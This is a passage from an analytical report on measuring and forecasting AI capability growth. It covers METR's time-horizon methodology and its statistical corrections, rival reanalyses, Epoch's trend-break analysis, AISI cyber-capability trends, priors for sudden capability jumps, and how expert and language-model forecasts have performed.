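At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. A 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 therefore give an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 1.19 hours, or 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. The figures for a slope of 0.6 are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

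METR calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

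### A penalty that pulled the wrong way

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised a slightly different quantity:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the slope toward zero. If the slope were zero, the curve would be flat, and a model would be as likely to complete a day-long task as a one-minute task.

The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. It applied only to the slope, so each curve could still shift left or right to match the model's overall success rate. In effect, the curve pivoted around a point in the middle of the task suite. A strong model succeeds more than half the time at that point, so its curve crosses the 50% level at longer tasks, and flattening the curve moves the crossing to even longer ones. A weak model's curve crosses at shorter tasks, and flattening it moves the crossing to even shorter ones.

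In the invented example below, a strong model succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks and a weak model on 25%. The slope falls from 1 to 0.9 while both success rates stay fixed.

| | 50% horizon, slope 1 | 50% horizon, slope 0.9 | 80% horizon, slope 1 | 80% horizon, slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 6 h | 6 h 47 min | 90 min | 87 min |
| Weak model | 40 min | 35 min | 10 min | 7.6 min |

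METR found the same pattern in its own results. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and lowered 80% horizons for almost all models. METR fixed the error by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR then tested whether another kind of shrinkage would help. For each pair of an AI model and a task family, it fitted the curve without that model's attempts at that family and predicted the missing results. Leaving out whole families prevents leakage between near-identical tasks. When METR pulled the slopes toward their common average instead of toward zero, predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. The best version gave all 20 models in the comparison a single shared slope, which meant estimating 21 numbers instead of 40.

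The value an estimate is shrunk toward therefore matters as much as how strongly it is shrunk. METR's published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 when it is fitted alone, and a shared slope of about 0.84. The penalty was moving the estimate down from 0.6 toward zero, when the evidence from other models suggested moving it up. A slope of zero was implausible because longer tasks are harder. The average of similar cases is usually a better target, as with partial pooling of incident categories.

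Cross-validation would not have caught the mistake, because the faulty version predicted held-out tasks about as well as the corrected one. The two curves are nearly the same over the lengths where there are plenty of tasks. They differ at the longest lengths, where there are few tasks to test them and where the horizons of the best models lie. The evidence for the shared slope is limited in the same way. Separate slopes add more noise than information within the suite, but that doesn't establish that the next model will have the same slope.

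### How far one model's horizon can move

The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 still depends on choices that had reasonable alternatives. The table gives results from METR's analysis. Values marked "about" are rounded or calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
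| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, improving the model's record surprisingly lowers its 50% horizon. AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. If a steep curve puts success on such a task at 99.9%, a failure there lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 units, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The best-fitting curve therefore has a shallower slope, which raises the 50% horizon, just as the faulty penalty did. Without these careless failures, the slope is steeper and the horizon shorter.

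One of the original 2025 paper's main authors points out in a note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because only two numbers describe the whole curve. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement. The author also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than the entire suite now contains.

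METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, and several methods that assume no particular curve. Reasonable modeling choices changed the estimated 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Estimates for other models changed less because their horizons are further from the longest tasks in the suite.

The time horizon is lower on private tasks because of a handful of results. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 34 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. On four of those five, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. A jump on public tasks could mean that the model had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.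 METR thinks the gains are real, because the model is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Even so, leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers the horizon by almost five hours.

METR's analyst felt least sure about the problem of noise in the task lengths. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are probably partly due to overestimation, so a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit.

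METR estimated the effect of noise in the task lengths with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). The analyst adds extra noise to the task lengths, sees how much the horizon changes, and extends that trend backward to estimate the horizon with no noise. Adding as much noise as the data already contain raised the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a little over half on average, which implies that the noise-free value is about 36% lower than the standard one. But the simulated increases ranged from nothing to 150%. Overall, METR judges that removing the noise may lower frontier horizons by about 30%, and that anything from 0% to 60% is possible. A cruder check, which treats every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

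All the alternatives in the table lower METR's time horizons, but counting people's failed attempts raises them. METR ignores these attempts on the grounds that they often fail for irrelevant reasons. However, a person who gives up after six hours still provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

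Growth rates are more stable than individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the rate unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's tests, doubling times changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length would change the rate, however. METR has human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, so if researchers consistently misjudge how long such tasks take, that error could account for some of the recent acceleration. More skilled people may also have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

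### Four curves through the same points

METR forecasts in two stages. It estimates a horizon for each model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons over time, which means it models them as growing exponentially. A LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), combines the two stages in one Bayesian model, which starts with a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and narrows it using the data.

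The post uses item response theory, which exam boards developed to compare students who answer different questions. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, each AI model has an ability, but here each task has its own difficulty and slope. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time humans need, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR's own statistical model, by contrast, treats all two-hour tasks as equally hard.

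The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line gives exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic curve gives accelerating growth, a power law can curve up or down, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted METR's data with nearly identical Brier scores, yet their forecasts differ by years. The table shows when each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true date with 95% probability if the model is right.

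| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The disagreement is large because the forecast extends far beyond the data. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the horizon doubled between six and seven times, from about three and a half minutes to about six hours. Getting from six hours to 125 years of full-time work takes more than 15 further doublings. A bend in the trend too slight to detect in the past data changes the forecast date by two and a half years.

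Each interval also assumes its shape is correct. A forecaster with no reason to prefer one shape would need a range of about five years, from mid-2028 to late 2033, plus some probability that the horizon never gets there. The author warns that even the individual intervals are too narrow, because the model treats human times as exact. The post also reports a fifth shape, in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it.

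A METR researcher replied that including older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author refitted all four shapes to the longer record, but the fits were again too close to tell apart. The longer record also bends visibly around 2024, and no single smooth curve matches that bend well.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

The LessWrong post also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons by a factor of about ten. The claim depends on the difference between a typical task and a random one. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks of average difficulty, 99% on easier ones, and 17% on harder ones. If each group makes up a third of two-hour tasks, the model succeeds on a random one only 65% of the time. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the length at which the model solves 80%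 of random tasks (the "marginal" horizon) is shorter than the length at which it solves 80% of typical ones. At 50%, the two effects cancel and the horizons are the same.

METR's tasks do vary this much. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to METR staff, METR's curve uses every attempt at every task of a given length, so the variation in difficulty is already in the data and makes the slope shallower. METR never calculates an average difficulty. The staff were responding to the author's initial assumption that METR measures horizons for typical tasks. For the latest model in the comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones.

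The author conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring typical tasks, but still doubted that the method measures random ones, because it never explicitly averages over difficulty. A statistician who works with METR also objected that the reanalysis treats estimated human times the same as measured ones, so errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

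METR's later tests make a tenfold error unlikely. One of them uses a local regression, which estimates the success rate at a given length from all tasks of similar length and assumes no S-curve. This is close to a direct estimate of the marginal horizon. It puts the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 67 minutes, close to the 70 minutes from the standard method. The author's final position, that 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions, is easier to defend than the claim in the post's title.

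The choice also affects forecasts. Under exponential growth, moving from typical to marginal delays a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. A delay of about this length is expected, because 110 minutes is about 4.5 doublings above 5 minutes, and the post estimates that each doubling takes 4.3 months. The post's claim that the choice shifts dates by no more than about a year holds only for the two accelerating shapes.

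### Difficulty inferred from the models' own results

Paying experts to attempt day-long tasks is expensive, so some researchers have tried to do without most measurements of how long tasks take humans. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Results were available for about half of the model-task pairs. The fit gives each task a difficulty based only on which models solved it.

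They then compared these difficulties with METR's human times. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, and a linear fit explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The method can use this relationship to estimate how long a person would need for any task that enough models have attempted.

On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's estimates were between half and double the fastest human team's time. On SWE-bench Verified, its estimates matched human annotations better than those Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. BRIDGE's horizon doubles about every six months, which Liu and colleagues present as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because BRIDGE uses METR's tasks and times to convert its results to human time.

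BRIDGE also gives a much shorter horizon for the best model at the end of 2025, about two hours. That is close to the 110-minute lower bound of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The extra benchmarks may explain some of the gap, and so may the direction of the regression. BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty, which pulls extreme predictions toward the average. If the average METR task took ten minutes, predicting difficulty from human time and then reversing the formula would turn a two-hour horizon into about three and a half hours.

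The method also has an upper limit, because it can't measure how hard a task is if every model fails it. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped such tasks from Cybench. METR can still place such a task on its scale, because it rates tasks by how long they take humans.

METR's method assumes that task difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and it predicted held-out results better. On this curve, difficulty for AI models hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. This matters for trends because moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

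Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The tenfold gain over the easier range took 21 months, and the 18-fold gain over the harder range took 14. If Fithian is right and the 12-hour figure is roughly correct, underlying ability sped up by more than the horizons suggest.

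### The ceiling of the task suite

That proviso has become hard to check. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the fitted curve still gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and the suite has nothing longer. To measure a horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. In a version of her post on another forum, Cotra notes that the suite had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Because the suite has too few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails, the upper end of the model's interval is five and a half times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half of it. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is.

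In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon tracker, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR described its June figures for a newer model as not robust, and by mid-August it had added nothing to the tracker since Mythos Preview. A forecaster can use the May value only as a lower bound, because models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours would look much the same on these tasks.

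METR responded by lengthening the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its next update, was published on 20 November. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer or have more open-ended goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

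Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but METR has had the fewest human completion times for these tasks, so noise in task lengths will probably matter more. A new suite also changes the estimates for older models. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Forecasts of the time horizon therefore need to name the version of the suite.

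Even a precise horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizon with records of real work at two AI companies. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

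Part of this gap comes from the definition of task length. Employees who know their own code finish tasks much faster than METR's outside professionals, possibly up to ten times as fast by the estimate Naam cites, so the same work counts as a shorter task. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons extrapolated from a capability index, beyond the range that METR can measure. But a factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. A regulator therefore can't read directly off METR's chart when AI could take over a day of real research.

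## Sudden gains in capability: trends, base rates and expert panels

Forecasts that extend a trend, such as METR's for time horizons, fail when capability suddenly rises faster than before. The rise can be a jump, in which one model lands well above the trend line and later models improve at the old rate from that higher level. It can also be a change of pace, in which the trend line becomes steeper.

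Suppose that horizons double every four months and a new model has twice the horizon that the trend predicts, which puts it four months ahead. If this is a one-time jump, the frontier will still be four months ahead of the old trend a year later. If the doubling time has also fallen to three months, the frontier will be eight months ahead by then, and the lead will keep growing. A regulator who mistakes faster growth for a one-time jump will set every later deadline too late.

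### Too few models to tell

The first surprising model fits both explanations equally well, so the forecaster has to wait for later models. On METR's January 2026 task suite, the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.54 doublings. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every three months, each model's estimate has an independent error of that size, and the doubling time has either stayed at 4.2 months or fallen to 3.

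After a year there are five models, counting the first surprising one. The two growth rates differ by 0.095 doublings a month, which is 1.7 times the measured rate's standard error of 0.057 and short of the usual threshold for significance. After 18 months and seven models, the difference reaches 2.8 standard errors, but by then the horizon will have grown 64-fold at the faster pace or 20-fold at the slower one. In practice the errors partly cancel, because METR tests every model on the same tasks, but real differences between models add noise.

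### Epoch's break in April 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept those that set a new record, which left 17. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date τ, the same kind of bend that the hackathon team used for incident totals:

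score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − τ)

Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint τ and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. At that date, the fitted slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for every number a model estimates:

AIC = *n* × log(sum of squared misses/*n*) + 2*k*

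*n* is the number of observations and *k* the number of estimated parameters, and a lower score is better. The single line scored 48.8 and the two-slope model 43.6. Epoch converts this gap into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the two-slope model. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each estimated parameter more heavily, gives a ratio of 5.7. When Epoch redrew the 17 points at random with replacement, the two-slope model had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples. The 90% ranges are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

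The evidence is weaker than the ratio of 13.5 suggests. AIC tends to select overly complicated statistical models when there are few observations, and the standard correction for this lowers the ratio to about 4. Searching 5,000 dates for the break also makes the model more flexible than AIC's penalty for one extra parameter accounts for. Only six of the 17 record-setting AI models came out before the break, three of them within two months of each other in the winter of 2021–22.

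Epoch's test also didn't include a jump. Fitting one to the 17 published scores gives almost the same AIC as the change of slope:

| Curve | AIC | Growth at the end of 2025, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 48.8 | 10.8 |
| Change of slope in April 2024 | 43.6 | 15.5 |
| Jump of 7.5 points in late 2024, same slope before and after | 44.0 | 8.9 |

Over two years, the last two curves would differ by 13 points, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

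Later work favours a mixture of the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and scored each curve's six-month predictions in a rolling backtest. On three measures, the best description was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

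This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but a forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the best-performing curve, because the first reasoning model came out that September. The three measures also lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can train models on the results. The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

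If reasoning models caused the break, its date is hard to explain. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the change in METR's data in February or March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning model, and notes that several non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend. Part of the explanation may be that a fit made of two connected lines cannot represent a jump. If Epoch's index jumped by 3 points in September 2024 and its slope also increased from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the old and new lines would cross 3/7.2 of a year (five months) earlier, in April. This would not explain why non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend.

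Epoch is somewhat reassured by a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both accelerations could come from a shared flaw in measurement, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. The spacing of Epoch's scores also depends on the curve it assumes, so a different curve could remove the apparent acceleration. The objection is weaker for time horizons, which are measured in human working time.

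### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on when the data begin. The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, to a month of full-time work (167 hours).

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
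| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

If growth had been steady, the three doubling times would agree apart from noise. The 95% range for the 2023 figure is 107 to 161 days, which excludes 196, so the pace probably did change. But that range accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and METR gives no range for the 89-day figure.

Some of the difference comes from the task suite. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite gives lower estimates for GPT-4 and higher ones for recent models, which makes the line steeper even though the models are the same. An analyst who chooses the starting date after seeing the chart can also fit noise, because they already know which date gives the fastest growth. It is safer to fix the date in advance or to average the forecasts from several starting dates.

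The same pattern appears in tests of hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. The study used METR's method with ten professional security experts. The estimated doubling time for offensive cyber capabilities was 9.8 months using data from 2019 onward and 5.7 months using data from 2024 onward.

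### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, using models since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaves open whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. AISI later described the two results as among the largest jumps it had observed.

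Leaving out each model in turn gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any one model. This check doesn't test whether the trend will continue. The test suite was also running short of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so its results place it above the trend but can't be used to measure how far above.

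AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that this limit affects how fast the horizon grows as well as its length. With 50 million tokens, the best model's horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models. A forecast of the doubling time therefore has to state the token limit.

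The latest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow.

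A jump from never succeeding to always succeeding can still come from a modest improvement. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps in a row, as in an earlier AISI simulation, with the same independent chance of success at each. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 3% of runs, and one that gets each right 99% of the time completes it in 72%. Tests with several levels of difficulty give a better measure of the gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top tier. These gains are large, but smaller than the Zero Energy result alone would suggest.

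### Estimating how often jumps happen

Even if nobody can predict a particular jump, a forecaster can estimate how often to expect one. The gamma-Poisson model used earlier for incident counts again gives a rate of (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *t*), now for a prior worth *a* jumps in *b* years and a record of *y* jumps in *t* years. The chance of at least one jump in the next *s* years is

1 − ((*b* + *t*)/(*b* + *t* + *s*))^(*a* + *y*)

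Suppose an analyst has counted two jumps in three years. A sceptical prior, equivalent to observing one jump in ten years, leads to a very different forecast from an open prior, equivalent to observing one jump in one year.

| | Sceptical prior | Open prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate before the data | 0.1 a year | 1 a year |
| Expected rate after the data | 3/13 = 0.23 a year | 3/4 = 0.75 a year |
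| 90% range for the rate | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 1.57 |
| Chance of a jump in the next year | 20% | 49% |
| Chance of a jump in the next three years | 46% | 81% |

The data don't settle the disagreement. If the next year passed without a jump, the estimates would be 0.21 and 0.60, still almost a factor of three apart. The data count somewhat against the sceptical prior, which gave only a 5% chance of two or more jumps in three years, compared with 56% for the open prior. Planners can reasonably calculate the forecast under both priors and check whether the decision changes. If a safeguard would be worth having at a 20% yearly chance of a jump, they can decide to adopt it without a better estimate.

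The count of two jumps is a judgement. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and if rival companies had found the same improvement, that would violate the Poisson assumption that events are independent. Counting them as one jump lowers the estimates to 0.15 and 0.50. The analyst also has to choose what size of gain counts as a jump, and when the record starts, without looking at the data. Starting the three-year record just before the first jump, for example, would inflate the rate.

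### A prior from the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of sudden advances in other technologies. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020) covers 37 trends. In ten cases, a single event brought more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have. These events include the first transatlantic telegraph, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean, and the first nuclear weapons, which multiplied the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

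The survey is useful evidence that large jumps occur in technologies with a long record of gradual progress, but it has serious problems as a source for a numerical prior. The researchers were looking for jumps and chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained one, so the rate of ten events in 37 trends overstates how often a typical technology jumps. The result also depends on how progress is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram but a much smaller one in destruction per dollar.

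The definition of a jump doesn't suit AI either. At one doubling every four months, a century of progress is 300 doublings, and ten years is a billionfold increase. No AI model could make such a jump, but a gain of six months' progress could matter a great deal to a regulator. If the 37 trends had covered a century each, the survey's rate would be one jump in 370 years. With that rate as the prior, the chance of two or more jumps in three years would be about 1 in 15,000. An analyst who saw two should conclude that the prior is for much larger events. Past jumps in AI benchmarks, measured in months of progress, would be a more relevant basis for the prior, although there are few of them.

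### How expert forecasts have done

A panel of experts can take account of things that a trend line can't, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, regularly surveys such a panel about AI. The panel's median forecast for the best 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with nearly eight months left, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 91% of that figure. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. At that pace, the best horizon would have passed the panel's forecast about 17 days later.

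The panel's median forecast for a benchmark of hard coding problems was 14%, and a model has since scored 33%. However, the model was tested on an earlier set of problems than the one the institute may use to judge the forecast, so the two percentages may not be comparable. The time-horizon forecast has a similar difficulty because METR changed its task suite in November.

Both results suggest that the panel expected slower progress than occurred, but they are weak evidence about its skill. Even good median forecasts should be too low about half the time, and one surprisingly strong generation of models would push both results in the same direction. The panel's ranges would be more informative because they show whether the experts considered the actual outcomes plausible.

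AISI's specialists also underestimated progress. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in hacking exceeded AISI's forecasts during 2026 even though AISI kept raising them.

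The Zero Energy prediction was not tested quite as AISI intended, though. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned. The result remains impressive because they had no login credentials and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed, but nobody knows how the Astra models would have done without the extra access.

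### Shrinking a trend towards a panel

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the panel and the trend. The panel's forecast can be the value toward which the trend forecast shrinks, just as the average growth of all risk categories was for each category. The combined forecast on the log scale is

log(forecast) = *w* × log(trend) + (1 − *w*) × log(panel)

If the two sources' errors are independent, the best weight *w* is the variance of the panel's errors divided by the sum of the two variances.

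Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Doubling every 4.2 months gives about seven hours by the end of the year, compared with the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours. If the trend and the panel are typically off by the same number of doublings, *w* is 0.5 and the combined forecast is 4.9 hours. If the panel's errors are usually twice as large as the trend's, *w* is 0.8 and the combined forecast is 6.1 hours.

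Estimating those variances is hard because few of the panel's forecasts have reached their deadlines. The errors also aren't independent, since the experts have seen METR's chart, so combining the two adds less information than the formula implies. A panel that is consistently too low is also a bad target, just as zero was for METR's slopes. The forecaster could correct for this by adding the panel's average past miss before combining, but two or three early results are too few to estimate that average.

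### Language models as forecasters

Language models could produce such forecasts far more cheaply than a panel. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight recent models on FABENCH, a benchmark of 287 yes-or-no questions about finance, politics, technology and six other fields, all posed as of 1 July 2026. The models could search for evidence, but only in material published before that date. To keep out later information, a separate language model checked the age of each web page without seeing the question or its answer.

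FABENCH converts the Brier score into an index on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Searching improved every model's score, by 3.4 points on average, and the best five models scored 57 to 58. Even the best had only about 31% less squared error than the constant forecast. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a forecast of 50% would have. They sometimes relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements, or on a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

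On 54 questions that also appeared on Polymarket, a betting site, the leading models matched the market, and three scored slightly higher. This is encouraging because the market is a strong baseline, but 54 questions are too few to establish a small advantage. The developers also wrote some of the other questions when they could already see the outcomes, which may have influenced what they asked. And a model that is good at predicting a company's earnings or an election may not be able to predict a time horizon a year ahead.

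*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a review by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), found no established evidence that language models extend numerical series more accurately than specialised methods. It cites one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models are more promising when useful information appears in text before it shows up in the data. A forecaster of AI indicators could therefore use a statistical model to extend the trend and a language model to look for announcements that might break it.

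### Evaluations that arrive late

These forecasts assume that a test for the relevant ability exists. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models the delay between a new risk appearing and evaluators detecting it, using METR's time-horizon data as an example. In the simulations, evaluators with limited budgets who carry on as usual can fall far behind. Bova recommends METR's S-shaped curve where suitable because it reduces the delay. This is probably because results on shorter tasks help predict results on longer ones, so evaluators can see an ability approaching before a model solves the hardest tasks.

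AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. If horizons double every 4.2 months, they grow 2.3-fold in that time, so a test set at the limit of today's models would be too easy by the time it was ready. To stay useful for a further year, the test would need tasks about 17 times as long as those the best current models can manage. People would then have to spend weeks on each task to establish how hard it is.

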